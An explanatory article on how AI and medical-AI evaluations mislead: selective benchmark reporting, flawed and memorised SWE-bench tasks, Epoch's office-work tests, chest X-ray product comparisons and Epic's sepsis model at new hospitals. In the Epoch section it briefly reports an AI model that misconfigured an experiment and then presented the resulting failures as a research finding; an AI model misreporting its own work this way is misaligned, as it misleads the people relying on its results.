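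So the numbers are mostly accurate for the questions the companies used, but companies still choose which numbers to put first. For example, τ2-bench tests models as customer service agents for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The introduction to OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement gives only the phone company score, 96.7 percent, and the results for all three appear at the end.

| τ2-bench stratum | GPT-5 | o3 (OpenAI's earlier model) |
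|---|---|---|
| Airline | 62.6 | 64.8 |
| Retail | 81.1 | 80.2 |
| Telecom | 96.7 | 58.2 |
| Mean of the three | 80.1 | 67.7 |

GPT-5 has a much higher average score, but nearly all of its lead comes from one stratum. An airline that upgraded its help desk because of the 96.7 score would have seen no improvement, according to this test.

### Flawed tests and memorised fixes

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for this, neither of which is that the tasks are too narrow.

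One reason is that many of the tests are faulty. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent). In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", but the description doesn't include that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another, the tests check for three bugs when the description covers only one.

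The other reason is that some of the answers were in the models' training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns, to try to draw out details that could only have come from training. All three reproduced the human fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when GPT-5 gave it only a task's identification code. OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks, so nobody can correct the scores for the effect.

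Later results fit this explanation. In September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0 percent, though no model could score above 83.6 percent if the 82 faulty tasks were impossible. The model failed only 15 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the faulty ones. Some faulty tasks are only very hard, and a strong model can sometimes guess what a test expects from the style of the surrounding code. But knowing the original fix would also help a model pass a test that rejects other correct solutions.

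Memorised answers and narrow data both raise a score, but they need different remedies. New tasks from the same twelve projects would remove most of the memorised answers but leave the test as narrow as before. Old public tasks in other languages would broaden the test, but those answers may also be in the models' training data. Epoch tried the first approach with the strategy video game Slay the Spire, which is nearly ten years old and therefore well covered in training data, and its sequel, which came out this year. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17 percent of its games at the original's hardest setting and 35 percent at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two rates don't measure how much prior knowledge helps, but the model evidently did not depend on it entirely.

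### More projects and more languages

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to Codesota's *SWE-bench*, it has 1,865 tasks from 41 actively maintained projects, divided into a public set, a set drawn from companies' private code and a set that its makers hold back. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both scored about 23 percent on SWE-bench Pro, compared with about 75 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

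The new tasks are harder, come from more projects and are less likely to be in the training data. All three changes contributed to the drop of about 50 points, but the scores alone can't show how much each one did. The ranking barely changed, with the two models practically level on both tests.

SWE-bench Verified no longer separates strong models, but SWE-bench Pro still can. The top three models on Vals AI's September list for Verified, from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI, scored 97.0, 96.4 and 96.2 percent, a spread of four tasks. Vals AI no longer runs Verified on new models, and Epoch AI labels it "Flawed". On SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3 percent in June 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*.

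OpenAI reports only the public part of SWE-bench Pro, so its scores are weak evidence of how well models work on private code. When OpenAI questioned models about these tasks, it found some memorised details but no complete fix.

Coding tests in languages other than Python are often small. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave 17 models 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a Ruby toolkit for building websites, with three attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first with 58 successes in 63 attempts, and Claude Fable 5 had 57. Opus 5 was also first on Vals AI's list, so it stayed at the top when the language changed. But three attempts at one task are not independent, and with only 21 tasks, a difference of one success is not meaningful. The two leaders differed more in cost, with Fable 5.1 finishing all its attempts for $75 and Opus 5 for $120.

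In September 2026, Anthropic's best public model was Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's was GPT-6 Astra. The companies' announcements did not compare the two. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* explains that neither rival model was out yet when the companies ran their tests, so Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra mostly with its predecessor.

Outside testers compared Fable 5.1 with GPT-6 Astra. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Fable 5.1 led by 70 to 67 on an index of coding tests, with each model working inside its own company's coding software. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. GPT-6 Astra led by 166 to 164 overall but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

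Anthropic's models led or tied for the lead in these 2026 coding comparisons, regardless of who ran them or whether the tasks were in Python or Ruby. The overall rankings varied more because they depended on how much of each index was coding.

### Eleven tasks from one employer

All these tests score work that a computer can check. Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work, which people have to judge. Mantell and Stewart describe the October 2026 round, in which six models got 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research project planning. Each model had roughly the context a new employee would get, its own workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

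Staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work, and a model's score was the share of requirements it met. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 65 percent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that 65 percent is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work. The requirements that models meet may also be the easier ones. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs it was supervising returned nothing, then reported those failures as a finding about the models.

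In November, Epoch repeated the test with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

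The test is small. With 11 equally weighted tasks, as in October, a 17-point gap amounts to a little under two tasks. Each model had one attempt per task, so luck could have affected the result. Epoch alone wrote the tasks, set the standard and did the grading, and more tasks from the same source would not show how the models would do at a hospital or an insurance company. The test is realistic but homogeneous, so its result is good evidence for research organisations that work like Epoch and much weaker evidence for anyone else.

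Epoch's choice of tasks also pushes the scores down. It removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Adding one perfectly solved task to 11 that average 65 percent would raise the average to 68. Removing solved tasks makes sense for a test of what models can't yet do, but it means that scores can stay flat or fall between rounds even if the models haven't become weaker.

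OpenAI's GDPval is a broader test, with tasks from many US occupations, and GPT-5.2 matched human experts on it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* argues that the benchmark must be missing much of what real jobs involve, because AI's economic effects have stayed muted. Slow adoption by companies could also be part of the reason for the muted effects.

Two varied tests from November 2026 also disagree on the best model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. GPT-6.2 Astra is first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from 11 fields such as law, chip design and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they chose fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most and deliberately left out government and real estate. They also call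 GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering, one of the 11 fields, so a company that bought a coding assistant based on the overall GDPx ranking would get a model they rate poorly for coding.

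## Seven chest X-ray products tested on the same patients

Epoch's test of office work was realistic, but all of its tasks came from one employer. A British comparison of AI products that look for lung cancer on chest X-rays is also realistic and also draws its cases from a single source. It has far more cases, though, and its answer key is more reliable because doctors later established which patients had cancer.

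Ahmed Maiter and colleagues at Sheffield Teaching Hospitals published the comparison in *Radiology* in May 2026. They ran seven commercial products on X-rays of 5,235 adults whom family doctors had referred, for any reason, between July 2020 and February 2021. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* lists the makers as Harrison.ai (which sells Annalise), Gleamer, InferVision, Milvue, Oxipit, Qure.ai and Rayscape. Specialist teams had diagnosed lung cancer in 1.6 percent of the patients. In 72 patients, or 1.4 percent, the tumour was also visible on the X-ray in hindsight, and the main results use those 72 as the positive cases.

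### How far apart the products were

| Measure | Lowest product | Highest product | Radiologists' original reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (%) | 20.8 | 77.8 | 59.7 |
| Specificity (%) | 58.9 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Positive predictive value (%) | 1.5 | 28.4 | about 37 (calculated) |
| Accuracy (%) | 58.7 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.94 | – |

The least sensitive product caught 15 of the 72 cancers, the most sensitive caught 56, and the radiologists had caught 43. A product with a specificity of 98.4 percent wrongly flags about 80 of the 5,163 patients without a visible cancer, and one with a specificity of 58.9 percent wrongly flags about 2,100.

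Every product gave between 10 and 2,039 more false positives than the radiologists. If a hospital sent each of those extra patients straight to a CT scan, the scans would cost between £1,200 and £244,000.

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. The lowest PPV was 1.5 percent, almost the same as the 1.4 percent of all patients who had a visible cancer, so a flag from that product gave the doctor almost no information.

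Accuracy is close to useless here because a program that never flagged anyone would be correct for 98.6 percent of the patients, a higher accuracy than all seven products and the radiologists achieved.

The AUC is based on the products' underlying scores rather than their yes-or-no verdicts. It is the probability that a random patient with cancer gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Six of the seven products supplied such scores. When Maiter's team used tumours reported by radiologists as the reference standard instead of confirmed cancers, the AUCs fell between 0.81 and 0.88, a much narrower range than with confirmed cancers. The products differed significantly in 4 of 15 pairs when judged against reported tumours, compared with 9 of 15 when judged against confirmed cancers.

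The products also disagreed about which patients to flag. Two products that each flag a random 10 percent of patients will agree on 82 percent of them, because both clear most people. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The seven products had a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Part of the disagreement is unavoidable, since a product that flags 40 percent of patients can't agree closely with one that flags 2 percent.

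The study shows that the choice of product matters a great deal, but a hospital can't use the results to choose one because, according to the Brazilian company RT Medical, the researchers anonymised them.

### Project AIR and its 144 nodules

An earlier comparison did name the products. *Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance for Radiograph Lung Nodule Detection* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the Dutch-led Project AIR on seven products that look for lung nodules, small spots that may or may not be cancer. The X-rays came from 386 patients at seven Dutch hospitals. A chest radiologist used CT scans to identify the 144 patients who had a nodule. Seventeen human readers also read a random subset of 140 X-rays.

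| | Project AIR (2024) | Sheffield comparison (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 386 | 5,235 |
| Source | seven Dutch hospitals | one UK hospital trust |
| Target | nodule confirmed on CT | visible, confirmed lung cancer |
| Share of patients with the target | 37% | 1.4% |
| Results by product name | yes | no |

Lunit's product had the highest AUC (0.93), followed by Annalise (0.90), Oxipit (0.88) and Milvue (0.86). The human readers averaged 0.81, and the products from Infervision, Siemens and VUNO did about as well. Annalise, Infervision, Milvue and Oxipit also took part in the Sheffield comparison, at least some of them with newer versions.

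According to Diagnostic Imaging, the products' ranking depended on the kind of nodule. On the faintest nodules, only Lunit (0.76) and Annalise (0.70) scored higher than the human readers (0.65), so Oxipit's and Milvue's overall lead over the readers came from nodules that were easier to see. On the smallest nodules, Siemens came second with 0.89, although it had no clear advantage over the readers overall.

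The products had similar AUCs in the two studies, but the difference for a doctor who receives their flags is very large, because 37 percent of Project AIR's patients had the finding the products were meant to detect.

### The same product with rarer disease

Let p be the prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. Then

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

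Positive predictive value is the number of sick patients a product flags divided by the number of all patients it flags, sick or healthy. As a hypothetical example, a product with a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 90 percent is used on 1,000 patients at each of three prevalences.

| Prevalence | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% (Project AIR) | 259 | 63 | 80% |
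| 1.4% (Sheffield) | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.6% (five NHS trusts) | 4 | 99 | 4% |

The product is the same in every row. A flag from it always multiplies the odds of disease by 70/10, or 7. After a flag, disease is likely if the odds started at 370 to 630, but still unlikely if they started at 14 to 986.

The last row uses the rate from *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 93,326 X-rays that family doctors had requested. Another article on UK primary care, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, gives a rate of 1.4 percent. Sheffield's rate is therefore plausible for Britain, but another British hospital might have half the cancer rate among its X-rays and, with the same product, about half the PPV.

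All seven products read the same X-rays, so prevalence can't explain the differences between them, but low prevalence does explain why even the best PPV was only 28.4 percent.

### What the makers' tests contained

Samsung's Auto Lung Nodule Detection, a real product, shows the effect. Earlier published tests used 800 X-rays from South Korea, Germany and the United States. Three quarters showed cancerous nodules, and none of the rest showed other diseases. Sensitivity ranged from 51.1 to 79.1 percent across the four sets of images. In *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, Maiter, Hocking and colleagues (2023) ran the same software on 5,722 consecutive X-rays in Sheffield. Its sensitivity was 60.9 percent, and it marked 0.18 false positives per image, against 0.10 to 0.30 in the earlier tests. Both results were in line with those tests.

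The software's positive predictive value (PPV) in Sheffield was 5.6 percent. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would have been about 92 percent if three quarters of the patients had been ill. If the hospital had given a CT scan to everyone the software flagged, it would have done 999 scans and found 60.9 percent of the cancers. Following the radiologists' reports would have taken 171 scans and found 66.3 percent. The software often mistook normal anatomy for a tumour, including the ends of the first ribs, which radiologists readily dismiss.

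Other makers have tested on quite different patients. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2020), Lunit's researchers used 5,485 participants in a US lung cancer screening trial. Sensitivity for cancer was 94 percent and specificity 83 percent, but the PPV was 3 percent because only about one participant in 200 had cancer. This prevalence was realistic, and the paper reported the low PPV alongside the sensitivity and specificity.

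*AI Improves Lung Nodule Detection in Multi-Center Study* (Robert, Sathyamurthy and colleagues, 2024), published by Qure.ai, tested whether the company's product qXR helped doctors find nodules. The 300 X-rays came from 40 US hospitals, so the sources were diverse, but every patient had also had a follow-up scan or X-ray, which many healthy people never need. In April 2026 the company publicised another test in *FDA-cleared chest x-ray AI shows great promise in missed lung cancer detection* (2026). The cases were cancers that doctors at one Cleveland hospital had first overlooked, and they came from a database for teaching trainee radiologists, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *AI-Driven Chest X-Ray Analysis Promises Enhanced Cancer Detection* (2026). Such cases can show whether software catches what people miss, but not how often it would flag a healthy patient.

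In Oxipit's earlier study of its own product, the product had a sensitivity of 99.8 percent at a specificity of 28 percent. Oxipit says the product is meant to report normal X-rays without a radiologist when it is highly certain, so it has to avoid clearing anyone who is ill. The study counted abnormalities of all kinds, so this sensitivity isn't comparable with any figure for nodules or cancer.

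### Thresholds

Most of these products compute a score for each X-ray and flag the patient if the score passes a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more cancers but also flags more healthy people. The AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, because it summarises how well the scores separate the two groups across all cut-offs. It doesn't depend on prevalence either, although it can change with the kind of patients tested.

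A study in Glasgow shows how much the cut-off matters for a single product. In *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms*, Duncan, Dudman and colleagues (2026) ran qXR on X-rays from family doctors and outpatient clinics, and a panel of radiologists judged which ones called for urgent investigation. qXR gives separate scores for 22 findings, such as nodules and cavities. The researchers first flagged an X-ray if the score for any of five findings passed Qure.ai's cut-off for that finding. They then combined the scores for four findings into one weighted score, using weights chosen from other X-rays from the same services, and tried two cut-offs for it. The table shows the results on 979 X-rays, 7.9 percent of which were positive.

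| Method | X-rays flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qure.ai's separate cut-offs | 11.1% | 42.9% | 91.6% | 30.3% |
| Merged score, lower cut-off | 23.8% | 83.1% | 81.3% | 27.5% |
| Merged score, higher cut-off | 12.5% | 59.7% | 91.6% | 37.7% |

Both versions of the merged score have an AUC of 0.872, but their sensitivities differ by 23 points because they use different cut-offs. The lower cut-off maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Duncan and colleagues chose the higher one to flag 15 percent of X-rays, about as many as the local radiologists could handle. On a separate sample, mostly of hospital inpatients, that cut-off flagged 25.8 percent. A cut-off that suits one group of patients may therefore flag more X-rays than staff can handle in another.

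The vendor's settings and the higher cut-off have the same specificity, so the 17-point gap in sensitivity between them comes from how the scores were combined. A buyer would get noticeably better results from the same software, but only after doing its own statistical study.

Judging by the published ranges, different cut-offs alone probably do not explain the spread in Sheffield. The product with a PPV of 1.5 percent can have caught at most 33 of the 72 cancers, because catching more would have meant more false positives than any product produced. It must also have had at least 950 false positives. By the same reasoning, the product with a PPV of 28.4 percent caught at least 32 cancers and had no more than about 140 false positives. Moving a cut-off to catch more cancers also produces more false positives. The first product had many more false positives and caught about as many cancers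 or fewer, so it was worse, whatever the makers intended.

Differences in labelling may explain some of the gap, however. Hall (2026) notes in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* that the makers' categories varied considerably, and the researchers had to match them to a common definition of a tumour. One product outlined a cancer in the right place but labelled it as a collapsed part of the lung, and another labelled two nodules as infection. A radiologist looking at the outlines might still have caught the cancer, but a hospital that acted on the labels would have missed it.

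Maiter's team says the right setting depends on how a hospital uses the product. A hospital that sends flagged patients straight to CT needs high specificity, while one that uses flags to decide which X-rays radiologists read first can accept more false alarms to gain sensitivity. Ranking products by sensitivity alone would favour those built to prioritise X-rays for reading.

### Three fracture detectors

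Thresholds also complicate a comparison of three products that look for broken bones. Luiken and colleagues in Munich ran them on X-rays of 1,037 adults, 29.6 percent of whom had a fracture. Morton reports the results in *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head*.

| Product | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rayvolve (AZmed) | 84.9 | 79.5 | 90.3 |
| BoneView (Gleamer) | 84.0 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
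| RBfracture (Radiobotics) | 77.2 | 60.9 | 93.6 |

RBfracture has clearly the lowest AUC in the table, but this may be because it is a weaker product or because its maker set the cut-off so that it raises fewer alarms. Each AUC in the table is the average of the product's sensitivity and specificity, which is what the calculation gives when a product has only one cut-off, so it depends on where the maker set that cut-off. Calculated this way, the AUC of the merged score in Glasgow would be 82.2 at the lower cut-off and 75.7 at the higher one, while its full AUC is 87.2.

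The mix of injuries also affected the results. The three products had similar AUCs on recent fractures, between 84.8 and 87.8, but these fell to between 64.2 and 73.4 on patients with several fractures. RBfracture was the best of the three at detecting fluid in a joint, with 73.6, and Rayvolve was the worst, with 58.

*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* found a similar split between two vendors' products on the same 1,707 X-rays. One had higher sensitivity for fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, and the other had higher specificity. The researchers found 3,573 abnormalities on CT but counted only the 55.4 percent that were visible on the X-ray when they calculated sensitivity. Excluding the rest is fair to software that analyzes only the X-ray, but it raises the measured sensitivity. In the 2023 Sheffield study, for example, the sensitivity of Samsung's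 product was 60.9 percent for all cancers and 68.0 percent for the visible ones.

### Realistic but from one place

The Sheffield patients were not selected by diagnosis, so the sample has the right mix of sick and healthy people. But it comes from one hospital trust and one model of X-ray machine, and 79.4 percent of the patients were white. Seven chest specialists had reported 91 percent of the X-rays, which makes the radiologists harder to outperform than those in many hospitals. The X-rays were taken during the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have changed who went to a doctor.

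The two Sheffield studies draw on a single source. Samsung's 5,722 X-rays and the 5,235 in the newer comparison cover the same months at the same trust, so most of the patients are almost certainly the same. Project AIR used X-rays from seven hospitals, but its mix of cases was artificial, unlike Sheffield's.

The trial by Woznitza and colleagues tested only one product, on a realistic mix of patients from five English trusts. Its table of results by finding shows another way a test mix can mislead. The software's specificity for "opacity", a cloudy patch on the lung, is only 40 percent in that table. The researchers calculated this on the 30.3 percent of X-rays where the software and the radiologist had disagreed. That leaves out all the healthy patients whom both had cleared, so the specificity over all the X-rays must be much higher.

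### Calls for a common test

In an editorial on the Sheffield comparison, Cornelia Schaefer-Prokop and Steven Schalekamp of Radboud University Medical Centre in the Netherlands write that researchers also need to find out why the products differ. They want scientists and professional societies to develop a common framework for testing AI products in realistic conditions. Project AIR, which they both worked on, is already a partial version of such a framework. Its test data stay confidential, so makers can't tune their products to the images, and the organisers can rerun the test when a company updates its software. The project invited makers to submit new products and updated versions for a second round (Besouw 2024, *Lung nodule detection on X-ray*).

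The comparison's main weakness is that participation is voluntary. Only 9 of 17 eligible products took part in the first round, including two that estimate children's bone age, and several companies declined. A company that expects to do badly has little reason to join. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that hospitals might one day refuse to buy from companies that stay out.

The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments and technologies, has asked for more research on thirteen chest X-ray products. They include products from all seven companies in the Sheffield comparison and from others such as Samsung and Lunit. NICE says the NHS shouldn't use the software for clinical decisions until there is more evidence, but hospitals that already have it may continue if they evaluate it and a clinician reviews every X-ray. A main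 gap in the evidence is that no study shows how accurate clinicians are with and without the software on patients referred by family doctors. The Sheffield comparison doesn't provide this evidence, because it tested the products without clinicians.

Even a product with good scores may not help patients. In Woznitza and colleagues' trial, hospitals used the software to move suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue on randomly chosen days. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without it, and the time to a cancer diagnosis hardly differed.

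Evidence is also thin for products that read CT scans. In *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2026) looked for research on 16 products with European approval. They found none for 6 of them and 60 peer-reviewed studies for the other 10. Only 40 percent of the studies used data from more than one centre, and 25 percent included scans from more than one manufacturer's machines. Fewer than half were independent of the company that sold the product, and none measured whether patients lived longer or better.

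## Medical models moved to new hospitals: scores that fall, hold or rise

Researchers have tested one widely used medical product at many hospitals, though it reads health records instead of scans. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released the model in 2018. It estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. The model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts about the patient into a risk. It gives every patient a new score from 0 to 100 several times an hour.

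### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic developed its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, which had supplied none of Epic's data. The stays dated from December 2018 to October 2019, and 2,552 of them involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert setting, a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis.

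According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit doctors and nurses better. Raising the threshold would reduce alerts, but it can't change the AUC.

The two tests differed in how they defined sepsis and which scores they counted, as well as in the hospital. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh considered Epic's analysis less useful to a hospital, but did not call it wrong.

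Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing matters. They calculated the model's AUC three times on 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, changing only which scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
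| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Epic's sepsis model can score better than Epic advertised or slightly worse than guessing on the same patients, depending on the cut-off time for its predictions. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The model uses antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its apparent accuracy comes from doctors already suspecting sepsis. An earlier cut-off also gives the model less data about each patient, which may explain some of the fall in its score.

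The gap between 0.63 and Epic's range thus combines the effects of a change of hospital and a change of scoring rule. The scoring rule can also affect results for models that aren't moved to a new hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that the discrimination of a locally trained model varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.

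Michigan's low score was not unusual. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled 11 sets of results from three studies and got an AUC of 0.65. All 11 AUCs were below Epic's range. Nine of them come from one study of nine hospitals, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest at the two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12 percent of stays, and highest at the two with less than 5 percent. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model also did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

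### The second version at four health systems

In 2022, Epic released a new sepsis model that, unlike the previous one, hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems, using the scores the model had produced in real time.

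| Health system | AUC | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Visits and stays with sepsis | Median length | PPV at 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 39% | 5.9% | 0.9 days | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 44% | 7.1% | 1.25 days | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 72% | 3.7% | 0.2 days | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 60% | 2.2% | 0.2 days | 20% |

Here the external scores match or beat the developer's. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at spotting sepsis that begins outside the hospital than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is harder to predict. A median stay of 0.2 days is about five hours, so the comparison groups at Emory and MetroHealth must include many people who came to the emergency department and soon went home. These people are presumably easier to tell apart from patients with sepsis than other seriously ill patients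 are.

Several features of the study favored the model. Each health system had adjusted the model to its own patients beforehand, so the test wasn't fully external. As Epic recommends, the researchers also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival without a blood count. At Michigan, these were 30 percent of all sepsis cases. The AUCs above are based on one verdict per patient, using the patient's whole series of scores. When the researchers judged each score by whether sepsis followed later in the stay, the AUCs fell to between 0.72 and 0.83.

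They ran the old model silently on the same patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites, and the new model beat it at every site. Comparing the old model's best result (0.84) with the new model's result at Michigan (0.82) would wrongly suggest that Epic had made its product worse. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still had the old one.

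### How often scores fall

Patel and colleagues also collected outside tests of Epic's other prediction tools, including the deterioration index, which flags patients who may need intensive care or die, and the no-show model, which predicts missed appointments.

| Epic tool | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in outside tests | Range in outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
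| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) | – |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| No-show | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Two tools kept their scores at new hospitals, and one tool's score fell slightly. The other three fell by 0.11 or more, even when the sepsis model's drop is measured from the low end of Epic's range. Even though all six tools come from one company, a buyer can't use one tool's results to predict how well another will perform at a new hospital.

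Models that read medical images usually score lower at new hospitals. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared the internal and external scores of 86 algorithms. Seventy did worse on external data, 42 by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 21, nearly a quarter, by at least 0.10. Algorithms developed on more data or at more institutions did not have significantly smaller drops. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review with 77 such comparisons, found an average loss of 6 percent, with results ranging from a 4 percent gain to a 44 percent loss. The typical drop is modest, but a buyer has no good way to tell in advance which product will have a large one.

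Pooled comparisons can also mislead. Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, combined studies of software that looks for broken bones on CT scans. Pooled sensitivity was 0.94 on internal test data and 0.85 on external data, while specificity was about equal, at 0.91 and 0.92. The difference in sensitivity is not a reliable measure of what software loses when it moves to a new hospital, because only two studies contributed to both groups and the researchers did not test the difference statistically.

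The external and internal test sets also cover different bones. According to the review's list of studies, 11 of the 16 external sets concern the spine and none of the 14 internal ones does. Software found 82 percent of spine fractures, against 92 percent of rib and 90 percent of skull fractures. It is unclear from the pooled figures whether spine fractures are harder to find or only seem harder because researchers mostly tested spine software on external data. The review's comparison of commercial products (sensitivity 0.77) with research models (0.88) is uncertain for the same reason, since the three products with results of their own all look for spine fractures.

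Comparisons within one study avoid this problem, but they are rare. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies of models that detect Parkinson's disease from data such as voice recordings, brain scans and handwriting. The median accuracy was 95.3 percent. Only 20 studies had tested on an outside dataset, and ten of those allowed a direct comparison. In eight of the ten, the external score was lower than the internal one. The AUC of one voice model fell from 0.98 to 0.78. The accuracy of a model based on MRI scans rose from 96.4 to 98.2 percent, and that of a model based on electrical recordings of the brain rose from 99.7 to 99.9 percent.

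Those two rises are small, and so were several of the external test sets. On a test of 50 people, one more or one fewer correct result changes the accuracy by two points. It is safer to say that these models' scores stayed about the same.

Scores also rose for software that judges how clean a patient's bowel is during a colonoscopy. *Bowel preparation assessment using artificial intelligence* (Cold, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean accuracy of about 0.85 in internal tests and 0.90 in external ones. Nearly all of that gain came from one system, which scored 0.59 internally and 0.94 externally. Scores for the other three systems with both figures rose or fell by at most 0.02.

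### Why a wider range of patients raises the AUC

A model's AUC can change from one hospital to another even if the risks it predicts are exactly right in both. This is because the hospitals can differ in case mix, meaning how much their patients vary in the traits the model relies on.

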